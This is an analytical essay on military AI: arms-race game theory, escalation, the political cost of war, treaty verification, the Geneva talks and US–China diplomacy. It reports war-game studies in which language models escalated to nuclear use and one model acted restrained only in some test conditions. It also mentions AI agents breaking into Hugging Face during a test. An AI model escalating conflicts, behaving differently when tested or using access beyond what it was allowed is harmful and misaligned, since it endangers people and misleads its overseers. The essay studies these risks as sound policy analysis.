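The model assumes a race with a single finish line, which military AI mostly lacks. An army with the second-best drones still has useful drones, and both sides can improve theirs for decades. A faulty drone may kill civilians or its own side's troops, but the contest continues and engineers can fix the fault. Information can also calm real rivals, as satellite photographs did when they showed that the Soviet Union had far fewer missiles than Americans feared. The model fits best if one state could build an AI that settled the contest for good, as in Amodei's "country of geniuses". For ordinary weapons, its main lesson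 is that a team with a rival close behind has a reason to cut testing, even if it knows the danger.

### Race rhetoric

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh of Cambridge distinguished the dangers of race rhetoric from those of an actual race and those of someone winning it. They argued that even if no race is under way, the rhetoric can create insecurity, discourage the discussion that safe development needs and make rivals look like enemies. It may also start a real race. They suggested presenting AI as a shared challenge that needs cooperation.

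The concern about arms-race rhetoric matters most in a stag hunt. If Northland's leaders keep announcing that they must win, Southland will think Northland is less likely to show restraint. Once Southland puts that probability below 2/3, it has a good reason to race. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, the speeches would make no difference, because both sides would race anyway.

ÓhÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), where he found little evidence that China was racing the United States to build superhuman AI and argued that claims of such a race could push both countries into one. His conclusion does not cover drones or targeting software, in which China is clearly investing.

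Talk of a race may also be accurate. Winston Churchill exaggerated some numbers when he warned about German rearmament in the 1930s, but he was right about the danger, and a government that had dismissed his warnings as rhetoric would have prepared too late. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's argument is therefore a good reason for officials to show evidence when they say a rival is ahead, but not a reason to keep quiet when they have it. The argument is also hard to test, because leaders who fear a race both talk about it and spend more, and the talk may not cause the spending.

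### Speed, error and escalation

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by about 9% within minutes, partly because trading programs reacted to one another, and then recovered most of the loss. The recovery began after a Chicago exchange automatically halted trading in one important contract for five seconds. Paul Scharre has warned of a "flash war", in which autonomous weapons react to each other in the same way. Two hostile armies have no shared institution that could pause them both.

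AI could also contribute to a war without firing anything. The World Economic Forum (2018) quoted Edward Geist, a nuclear-security researcher at RAND, who feared that new AI capabilities might convince people that they would lose if they hesitated. If a surveillance system seemed able to find every missile launcher, the country being watched might expect a disarming first strike, and perhaps fire its missiles before it lost them. This could happen even if the system worked less well than that country believed. So even intelligence analysis, which seems much safer than an autonomous weapon, can be dangerous in a nuclear crisis.

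Removing people from weapons may also calm a crisis. In June 2019, Iran shot down an uncrewed American surveillance aircraft. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of a drone. He might have decided differently if a pilot had died. *Wargame of Drones* (2022), by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, found that national-security professionals retaliated less after losing a drone than after losing a crewed aircraft.

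This objection is serious, but it concerns only the loss of a machine. A machine that kills people by mistake may provoke retaliation just as a pilot who made the same mistake would, and faster reactions leave leaders less time to explain what happened. The escalation argument applies most strongly to systems that can attack people or threaten nuclear forces before anyone can intervene, and only weakly to uncrewed surveillance aircraft.

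### War games played by language models

Researchers have tested whether AI systems themselves tend to escalate. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. In each game, copies of a single model controlled eight invented countries for 14 turns. According to a summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most models escalated, some developed arms races, and a few runs ended in nuclear use. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern. Those models are now obsolete, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

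In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the political scientist Kenneth Payne tested three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, in games where each player led one of two invented nuclear powers in a crisis. Every pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

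At least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and players threatened strategic nuclear attacks in 76%. Claude used nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. The models never chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. Payne told Axios that the models were "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold" (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026).

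GPT-5.2's behavior changed most with the circumstances. In open-ended games, it seldom used nuclear weapons and never beat another model. In games with a deadline, it always used them and won six of its eight games against the other models. A developer who tested it only in open-ended games might have concluded that it was reliably restrained.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but a model chose it only once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower step, and a rule simulating accidents raised it to the maximum. The rule gave nuclear-level actions a 5–15% chance of moving one to three steps up the scale, and never moved them down. *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counts 46 such accidents and objects that some of the reported totals include them.

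The scoring rule may matter even more. On each turn, the player who escalated further generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two players' actions, and a large enough gain won the game. A model playing to win therefore had a reason to escalate, whatever its general tendencies. Payne also acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions and newer models may behave differently.

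No direct replication of Payne's study seems to have appeared. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) came closest, with a game about a border dispute between two nuclear powers. The AI players avoided war when they set their own goals, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its terms, the players used nuclear weapons. Each version had only a few runs, and players could write their own moves instead of choosing from a list. League and Dawson therefore cannot tell whether the goals or the free choice of moves explains the difference from Payne's results. They estimate that a few hundred runs with a single model could separate the two explanations.

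Training data may also contribute. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that published writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, with much less on how to accept defeat or end a war. They add that such games provide evidence about language models, not about how human leaders would behave. League and Dawson saw a model repeat its training in their Napoleonic games, where France always invaded Russia in 1812, no matter what had happened before.

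The largest recent test had a less alarming result. Jensen and colleagues put 151 scenarios to eight American and Chinese models, varied the country and the wording, and asked each question five times, producing about 380,000 answers. Nuclear use made up less than 2% of each model's answers about escalation, while nuclear threats made up 8–22%, depending on the model. Advice to North Korea included a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time, compared with 10% for the United States.

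These figures are closer to Payne's than they look. The average game in his tournament had about 31 decisions, counting both players. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it. With a chance of about 9% per decision, the share of games would rise to 95%. Small risks add up in a long crisis, so a low rate for single answers is not very reassuring.

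The answers were also inconsistent. A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% it chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others, so an officer who asked twice might get opposite advice. However, Jensen and colleagues offered fixed choices in a single exchange and had no human answers for comparison, so the test does not show whether generals would have been more restrained or more consistent.

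Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Payne says nobody proposes giving those decisions to language models. The immediate danger is that such models will influence the people who decide, by drafting options or estimating what an enemy will do. The experiments justify keeping untested models away from that work. They do not support a halt to all military AI research, because such a halt would have prevented the experiments themselves. League and Dawson, for example, work at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear-weapons laboratory.

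### The lower political cost of war

Governments have to explain soldiers' deaths to voters. In October 1993, 18 American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu, and within days President Clinton announced that US forces would leave Somalia. If the United States had sent machines, it would have lost equipment rather than soldiers.

In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue that autonomous weapons make wars more likely. A strong state could attack a weak one with less opposition at home, and equally strong states might start small clashes that grow into larger wars. They assume, for the sake of argument, that the weapons kill no more civilians than soldiers would, and they think the danger grows as the weapons improve.

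Suppose ten wars would each kill 10,000 people, or 100,000 in total. If autonomous weapons cut the deaths per war by 60% but tripled the number of wars, 30 wars would each kill 4,000 people, or 120,000 in total. A study that counted only the deaths per war would find that the weapons had saved lives.

A weaker state that cannot kill an attacker's soldiers might turn to terrorism or assassination. Fewer soldiers on the battlefield would also mean fewer witnesses to tell journalists and legislators what happened.

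The Libyan war of 2011 shows how war can become politically easier even without autonomous weapons. American law requires a president to end hostilities within 60 days unless Congress approves them. The Obama administration argued that its air campaign did not count as hostilities, partly because it had no ground troops there and American casualties were unlikely. In June the House of Representatives voted 295 to 123 against authorising the campaign, but it continued. Autonomous weapons would let future presidents make the same claim about more kinds of war.

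This argument makes the uncomfortable assumption that soldiers' deaths are a useful restraint on politicians. The same reasoning would count against body armour and field hospitals. Casualties also restrain some governments far more than others. Russia has continued its war in Ukraine despite enormous losses, so keeping soldiers at risk may hold back democracies but do little to stop their rivals. And some wars that governments avoid for fear of casualties may be worth fighting, such as an intervention to stop a genocide.

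Supporters of restraint can answer that war can remain politically difficult for a government even if none of its soldiers die. Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose public reports on where states use autonomous weapons and what happens there. They would also require a significant human presence on the battlefield. But a law requiring a vote before any long campaign, with or without troops, would address the concern without putting soldiers in danger. The argument supports such limits better than it supports a halt to research.

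### Whether machines should kill at all

One argument for restraint, unlike the others, does not depend on predictions. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in a 2013 report that machines should not have the power of life and death over humans because they lack both morality and mortality. On this view, killing is acceptable only if a person has considered whether there is good enough reason for it and will answer for the decision. A machine can match a body to a target profile, but it cannot appreciate what it means for someone to die. Killing by machine therefore wrongs the victim, even if the victim was a lawful target whom a soldier would also have shot.

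In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow added that nobody might be fairly to blame when such a weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime. Its programmers could not foresee the choice, the commander did not make it, and punishing a machine makes no sense. This argument is less convincing if the commander knew the weapon was unpredictable and launched it anyway, because the commander is then responsible for taking that risk.

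The strongest objection to the argument from human dignity is that machines might kill fewer civilians. Suppose that an attack by soldiers would kill 20 civilians and an attack by machines would kill ten. The ten who would survive only the machine attack might not accept human dignity as a reason to send soldiers instead. Soldiers also kill out of fear, revenge or hatred, and artillery crews often fire at people they cannot see.

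Defenders of the principle can reply that most people already accept some limits even when observing them leads to deaths. A ban on torture remains right even if torture would sometimes produce information that prevents an attack. The comparison with artillery is harder to answer, because if a commander may order a barrage on a field full of enemy soldiers, it is not obvious why the commander may not send drones to attack them. The argument for restraint is most convincing for weapons that pick out particular people by their faces or behaviour, because a machine then applies the reason for killing each person.

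### When one state restrains alone

The most serious objection to all four arguments is that restraint by one state may encourage another to attack it. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union, in return for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain. Russia invaded in 2014 and again, on a far larger scale, in 2022. Nobody can be sure that the weapons would have deterred Russia, which had kept control of the launch codes, and Ukraine might have been unable to keep them in working order. Even so, any Ukrainian government is unlikely to give up its drones in return for similar assurances.

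A state can show restraint without becoming defenceless. When the United States gave up biological weapons, the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme but never attacked the United States with them, at least partly because the United States could retaliate by other means. The danger of restraint therefore depends on whether the state has another way to deter attack. Payne's games provide little evidence on this question because, although GPT-5.2 lost when it held back, the rules gave territory to the player who escalated further.

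This objection most weakens the argument that research drives research. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state that holds back alone gets the worst result and its rival gets the best. In a stag hunt with the payoffs above, holding back first makes sense only if the state is more than two-thirds confident that its rival will follow. Without that confidence, the argument supports making restraint depend on what the rival does and preferring plainly defensive weapons.

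Much of the escalation argument holds even if rivals show no restraint, because a state has its own reasons to avoid starting a war by mistake. If its software launched a nuclear missile after a false alarm, it would suffer the retaliation whether or not its rival had similar software. Keeping AI out of launch decisions, and testing any model that advises leaders in a crisis, can therefore make sense for a state acting alone. Slowing down missile defence would not, because a ship that waits for a human decision may be sunk.

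Making war politically easier is dangerous mainly when a government can choose whether to fight. A country under invasion doesn't have that choice, and its voters are unlikely to object to drones that reduce the risk to their soldiers. The danger is still a reason for legislatures to control decisions to start or join a war, which any state can arrange without giving up weapons.

The moral argument against letting machines kill people still holds in principle under arms-race pressure, because a rival's wrongdoing does not make the same act right. But defenders of an absolute ban have to accept that a state that follows it may lose soldiers, territory or a war. The principle would also forbid a drone from choosing to attack a tank with a crew inside, which is stricter than the Red Cross's proposal to ban autonomous weapons that target people. A state could still use autonomous weapons against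 missiles and uncrewed drones, and keep a human in the loop for attacks on people. How much it would lose depends on how often jamming or the speed of combat makes that human decision impossible.

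## Whether states can agree on limits and check them

The danger of restraint depends largely on whether states can catch each other cheating. NSCAI expected Russian and Chinese promises on autonomous weapons to be empty, and Matheny told senators that a verifiable pause was close to impossible. If they are right, a state that keeps an agreement may be the only one holding back. But even someone who completely distrusts China and Russia could support a treaty with them if states could detect cheating in time.

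### How good the checks have to be

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each state gets 3 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Suppose Northland and Southland sign a treaty and Southland keeps it. Northland gets 4 if it cheats unnoticed, but 1 if Southland catches it and starts racing too.

Let *d* now stand for the probability that Southland catches the cheating and answers it in time. Cheating is then worth 4(1 − *d*) + *d* on average, or 4 − 3*d*. Keeping the treaty is worth 3, so Northland should keep it when *d* is above 1/3. For example, cheating is worth 3.4 when *d* is 20%, but only 2.5 when *d* is 50%.

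Catching one in three cheats sounds achievable, but the required share rises with the payoff from racing alone. If that payoff were 10 instead of 4, cheating would be worth 10 − 9*d*, and Southland would have to catch 78% of cheats. That is closer to the contest Amodei imagines, in which one side gets a "country of geniuses". A limit on slightly better drones would need much weaker checks.

False alarms also raise the detection rate the treaty needs. Suppose Southland wrongly accuses an honest Northland with probability *f* and starts racing, which leaves Northland with a payoff of 0. Keeping the treaty is then worth 3 − 3*f* to Northland, and it beats cheating when *d* − *f* is above 1/3. With a 20% chance of a false alarm, the checks must catch more than 53% of real cheats. If Southland always accused Northland, it would catch every cheat, but Northland would have no reason to comply.

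Repeated inspections can catch slow cheating even if each one is unlikely to detect it. If a yearly inspection has a 10% chance of detecting a violation, a four-year project has a 34% chance of being caught at least once. But a software update that takes an afternoon may happen entirely between inspections.

All this assumes that Southland shows restraint. If Northland expects Southland to cheat, Northland does better by racing, however good the inspectors are. In the stag hunt, by contrast, neither state wants to cheat on a partner that shows restraint, so the checks only have to reassure each that the other is doing so.

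Detecting a violation is also easier than responding to it. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing such a missile. Russia denied it and went on to deploy the missile. In 2019 the United States left the treaty, which released Russia from the limit it had broken.

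### Biological weapons, chemical weapons and blinding lasers

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons but did not provide for inspections. A state that suspected another could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. American officials suspected the truth, but Russia did not admit it until 1992.

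The lack of inspections also hurt the side that kept the treaty. Ken Alibek, a senior manager of the Soviet programme, later wrote that he had been sure the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their old sites in December 1991. States spent years negotiating inspections for the treaty. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats while exposing the secrets of its drug companies and its defence against biological attack.

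Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, members declare their stocks and relevant factories, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit the factories and watch the members destroy the stocks. By July 2023 members had destroyed everything they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. Syria, which joined in 2013, had not declared everything, and the organisation's investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin in 2017. Britain blamed Russia for poisoning a former spy in Salisbury with a nerve agent in 2018. Any member may demand a short-notice inspection of another, but none ever has.

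These inspections work best against large arsenals, because an army needs tonnes of nerve agent to affect a battle, and that much requires factories, depots and trained troops. They work less well against assassination, which takes only a few drops.

The ban on blinding lasers has held without inspectors. In October 1995 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons outlawed the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people permanently. At the time, a Chinese company was already advertising a portable laser that could injure eyes, and the United States had just cancelled a similar project. No army has since made such a laser a regular weapon. Armies gave up little, because they could still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and dazzle people temporarily, and they had many other ways to put an enemy soldier out of action.

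Military AI is as easy to hide in civilian laboratories as biological weapons are. Its largest models need buildings that are easy to spot, as chemical arsenals did, but smaller programs can be useful without them. The ban on blinding lasers is an encouraging precedent mainly for systems that governments hardly want, such as automatic nuclear launch, and a poor one for jam-resistant drones, on which Russia and Ukraine already depend.

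### What inspectors could look at

Nuclear inspectors measured physical objects. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors under the INF Treaty had to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside but had different warheads. Experts built a detector that distinguished the missiles by the neutrons they emitted, so nobody had to take one apart.

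No instrument can do this for AI. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, point out that existing methods cannot reliably detect the harm a system might do before it happens. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks have not yet produced evidence that all their colleagues would accept, and a suspicious foreign government would be harder to convince.

Inspectors could still learn something from hardware. They could count drones and control stations and check whether each drone has a radio link. Without that link, an operator cannot supervise a drone after launch, and without a suitable onboard computer, the drone cannot pick its own targets. But many modern drones have both, and the computer may only be used for navigation. Inspectors would then learn only what the drone could do with the right software.

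**Tests and deployed units** give better clues. Satellite images can show a swarm over a test range but not who chose its targets. Foreign observers on the ground could at least count the operators, and European states have let observers watch large troop exercises since the Cold War. If ten people control a thousand drones that all strike within a minute, they can hardly be choosing each target. Training manuals and the organisation of units would show whether an army expects its drones to strike without an operator choosing each target.

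Logs could help settle what happened in a particular attack. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armies record the evidence behind each engagement and the operator's decision. The army would keep the record secret but deposit a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the record. Changing even one character of the record would change the code. In a dispute, investigators could ask for the record and check whether anyone had edited it since the attack. They could not tell whether it had been accurate to begin with, or whether some drones had kept no record.

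**Data centres** are the easiest part of AI to find, since the largest use as much electricity as a city. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit suggested that AI chips should occasionally save a copy of the model they are training. The developer would give inspectors a record of the training, and they would rerun short parts of the training to check that the results matched the saved copies. Inspectors would also need to know where the chips were, so that nobody could train a second model elsewhere.

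Data-centre checks suit the very large systems for which the detection threshold is highest. They would miss most drone software, which can run on a computer the size of a paperback and needs far less computing power to train. US limits on the chips China can buy also make chips harder to track, because they give China a reason to build its own and to hide any it has smuggled in. US treasury secretary Bessent said China had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it may buy under licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

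### Software that changes after the inspection

An inspector may confirm that a drone waits for an operator to approve its target, but its owner can load a version that doesn't wait the next day, perhaps by changing one setting. Hashes offer a partial remedy here too. Inspectors could compute a hash of the approved software, then check randomly chosen drones to see whether the installed version still matched. But Ukrainian and Russian engineers keep changing their software to beat jamming, and neither army would open its drones to the other during a war. Such checks could work in peacetime, but a government would learn little from them about what its rival might do in the first week of fighting.

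Secrecy is another obstacle, because an enemy who read a drone's target profile would know how to hide or what to imitate. The neutron detector avoided this problem because it revealed the type of missile and little else.

Fujimoto and Benz, following Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, add that private companies lead AI development while governments led nuclear development, and that AI may change faster than diplomats can negotiate. They suspect it is too early for binding limits. In the meantime they favour confidence-building measures, such as sharing information about military research, which lower the risk of misunderstanding without restricting any weapon. Even nuclear limits are hard to keep in force. New START, the last treaty that capped American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

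### Human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. It was the first time the two countries had said so together. The statement contained no definitions and no means of checking compliance. It was also narrower than a 2022 promise by the United States, Britain and France to keep human control over every action critical to "informing and executing" such a decision. The Lima statement covers only the decision itself, so it would permit software that detects an attack, estimates the enemy's intentions and recommends a response.

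States may keep the promise anyway, for the same reason the laser ban has held. Letting software launch missiles would endanger the state that did it, and would add little to the deterrence that submarines already provide. Outsiders cannot inspect a nuclear command system, but they have less need to when its owner also fears automated launch.

### The military-AI summits

Governments have also discussed military AI at a series of summits, which produced non-binding documents. The Netherlands hosted the first in The Hague in February 2023. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed its call for responsible use, and Russia did not take part. A similar number endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action" in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not.

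At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and the United States and China declined. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, told reporters there that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries remained unrestricted. Yet a non-binding declaration hardly restricts anyone. The United States and China seem to have refused more because they objected to the direction of the talks, or saw no benefit in signing, than because they feared a military disadvantage. Kenya will host the next summit in April 2027.

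### The Geneva talks

The most important talks take place under the same convention that produced the laser ban. It has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any one member can block an agreement (CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*). The December 2021 review conference sent the question of autonomous weapons back to a group of government experts after Russia, the United States and others resisted binding rules (Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*).

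Between 2024 and 2026 the experts met for 30 days under the Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, and on 4 September 2026 they adopted a report by consensus. It describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is, affirms that the law of war applies, and requires human judgment and control. According to Al-Monitor (2026), a draft from earlier in the year called for "context appropriate human judgment and control". This wording combined the American preference for "judgment" with the campaigners' preference for "control". Italy's delegate later explained that people may exercise this control "directly or indirectly", so a commander who only sets the area and the type of target could claim to meet the requirement.

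The experts reached consensus partly by deleting parts of the text. In August the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had listed what the text had to keep, including a ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit, and requirements that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an automatic transcript of a meeting the week after the report, records Brazil's complaint that the text no longer referred to reliability, predictability and traceability and that its prohibitions were weaker. Austria said a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute.

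The loss of traceability matters most for verification. Traceability means being able to reconstruct afterwards what a weapon did and who decided what. Without records of this, an investigator has little but wreckage to examine. The experts also failed to agree on when a state must review a weapon again after modifying it, which is the same problem as the software update on Tuesday. France and the United States both said this question was unresolved.

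Support for a treaty has grown in the UN General Assembly, where, unlike in the convention, no state has a veto. In 2025 the assembly asked the convention's members to complete the experts' text "with a view to future negotiations". Stop Killer Robots (2025) reports that 156 states supported that resolution. On 29 October 2026, 163 states in the assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, backed a resolution calling for negotiations on rules. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia (Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*). Such resolutions aren't binding. The five opponents and China include the countries with the most advanced military AI, so the count is better evidence of world opinion than of what a treaty could restrain.

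The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations. *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (The News, 2026) reports that Russian objections over procedure forced several formal meetings to be cancelled. Excélsior had reported beforehand that Russia wanted to stop the European Union from using the conference to denounce the war in Ukraine.

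The members reached a compromise on 21 November. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the experts' mandate is to "develop" an instrument, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts have two years, and Anews reports that they may also recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that a binding instrument was still possible.

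She is right that the mandate permits one. It is also more specific than the experts' previous mandate, which was only to formulate elements of an instrument. But the members will again decide by consensus in 2028, and a state that would not accept the word "negotiate" in 2026 has given no sign that it will accept a treaty then.

### What the United States, Russia, China and the Red Cross want

The United States prefers to spell out existing law. In 2023 it and six allies, including Britain and Japan, submitted draft articles that would prohibit autonomous weapons that already cannot be used lawfully. According to Breaking Defense (2023), the United States feared that a treaty would put the countries that obeyed it at a disadvantage, which is a concern about verification. At the meeting in September 2026, the American delegate praised the experts' report, asked for more sessions and technical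 subgroups, and suggested that states voluntarily tell each other how they apply the law to these weapons. In October, Excélsior reports, the United States proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding text, while the Red Cross and campaigners wanted a treaty within a year.

Voluntary exchanges would be useful, but they would reveal a state's policy, not whether its units followed it. Five years is also a long time for weapons that Russia and Ukraine modify every few weeks.

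Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions or bans. It argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians in war. It also said that humans should control these weapons, but that each state should decide how. If every state sets its own standard of control, no inspector can show that a state has broken its standard. Russia wants the talks to stay within the convention, where it has a veto.

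China has called for a ban, but on a very small class of weapons. The working paper it gave the Geneva experts in 2022 lists five characteristics of an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon:

- It is lethal.
- No human intervenes or has control during the whole of its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills indiscriminately, whatever the conditions or targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and develops abilities beyond what people expected.

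The list makes sense only if a weapon must have all five features to be banned, since even a rifle has the first. Hardly any army would want a weapon with all five, because it might kill its owner's troops and nobody could switch it off. A loitering munition that hunts vehicles by itself but can be recalled would be allowed if it obeyed the law of war, and so would many of the weapons that worry campaigners most. China could therefore sign its own ban without giving up anything it is known to be building.

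China's diplomacy leaves it similar freedom. In September its delegate asked only for a "mutually acceptable" mandate. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told Excélsior that China was deliberately ambiguous, since it supports a binding instrument "when conditions have matured" and can decide for itself when they have.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants the experts' text to include its proposed ban on targeting people, worded to cover any autonomous weapon that a person's presence, proximity or contact can trigger. It also wants to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a day. The bus is a lawful target while the soldiers are aboard, but a weapon that identified it then might strike after its ordinary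 passengers had returned. A tank is much less likely to become a civilian object before the strike.

These rules would be easier to check than a rule about human control. If autonomous drones kept hitting buses or people on foot, investigators could tell from the casualties without knowing what any operator had approved. They would still have to prove that software chose the targets, and an army could always claim that a pilot did.

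Supporters of a treaty could leave the convention and write one without the opponents, as states did with anti-personnel mines in 1997. Singapore's delegate warned in September that a treaty without the states most capable of building autonomous weapons would hardly be effective. The mine treaty has had more mixed results. The United States never joined but stopped using these mines almost everywhere for decades, so the treaty probably influenced some outsiders. But several European members have recently withdrawn because they feel threatened by Russia, which never joined either. A treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure as soon as a member had to fight a country outside it.

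### The US–China dialogue since September 2026

The United States and China have made more progress in bilateral talks than in Geneva, though mostly in words. On 25 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a channel for reporting incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that China's statement the next day used almost the same sentences but called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both sides promised a further exchange in or by November.

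On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep "human judgment firmly in command", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

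This would go far beyond the Lima statement if it were a firm commitment. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither government put it in a written statement after the talks. Bessent also described it in two ways in the same interview, first as covering "any military decisions" and then "major" operations. A rule for every decision would forbid a drone from choosing a truck as a target by itself, and might stop a ship's gun from shooting down a missile automatically. Neither would be forbidden by a rule that covered only major operations, since a person will order the operation anyway. The United States had voted against negotiations in the First Committee three weeks earlier, which makes the weaker reading more likely.

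The incident channel is more modest and more practical. It could reduce false alarms, the *f* in the earlier calculation, by letting one government explain an accident before the other mistakes it for an attack, though it would not help either side catch cheating. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. There is a recent precedent for such a break-in. In July, hundreds of agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the American AI company Hugging Face during a test.

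Triolo thinks each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. They would also need technical staff to run the channel. By 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). Neither appears to have announced a formal session of the dialogue by early December, although the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen may have taken its place.

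A communication channel also requires both sides to be willing to use it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Pentagon asked for a secure call between the two defence ministers, and China declined.

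## Which military AI research could stop and which could continue

A government that cannot get a treaty, or even get its rival to talk, can still stop some of its own military AI work. Many people on each side, including NSCAI and the researchers who signed the 2015 letter, already want something between continuing and halting, although debates about military AI are often framed as a choice between the two.

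### Three kinds of partial halt

A state can halt its research by function, by stage or by condition.

A **halt by function** ends all work on one job, such as choosing people as targets, from the first experiment to use in battle. This halt gives the most lasting protection, because nobody can steal, export or inherit a weapon that does not exist. But the state also gives up the weapon where it would do little harm, as with a sentry gun in an empty border zone. It is also hard to decide where the function begins. In 1993 the US Congress banned research that could lead to a new nuclear weapon with a yield below five kilotons. The Bush administration later complained that scientists could not tell which research "could lead" to one, and Congress repealed the ban in 2003. The boundary is even harder to draw for AI, because software that detects pedestrians so that a lorry can brake does much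 of the same work as software that finds people for a weapon.

A **halt by stage** allows research and testing but not fielding. It prevents mistaken or unlawful attacks, and the state keeps the engineers, data and test ranges it would need to catch up with a rival. But the army can't learn things that only use teaches, such as how an enemy adapts. This halt is also easy to reverse. In 1978 President Carter postponed production of the neutron bomb, a nuclear weapon that kills mainly by radiation, and three years later President Reagan ordered production. A rival who expects such a reversal will react to the research anyway, so a halt by stage does little to slow an arms race.

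A **halt by condition** lasts while rivals also hold back, or until a system passes a test. From November 1958, without a treaty, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all stopped testing nuclear weapons, which spared the world nearly three years of fallout from their tests. On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union began a long series of tests that it had prepared in secret, and the United States resumed two weeks later. A side that prepares to resume during a reciprocal halt gets a head start, even though the other side may resume when it does.

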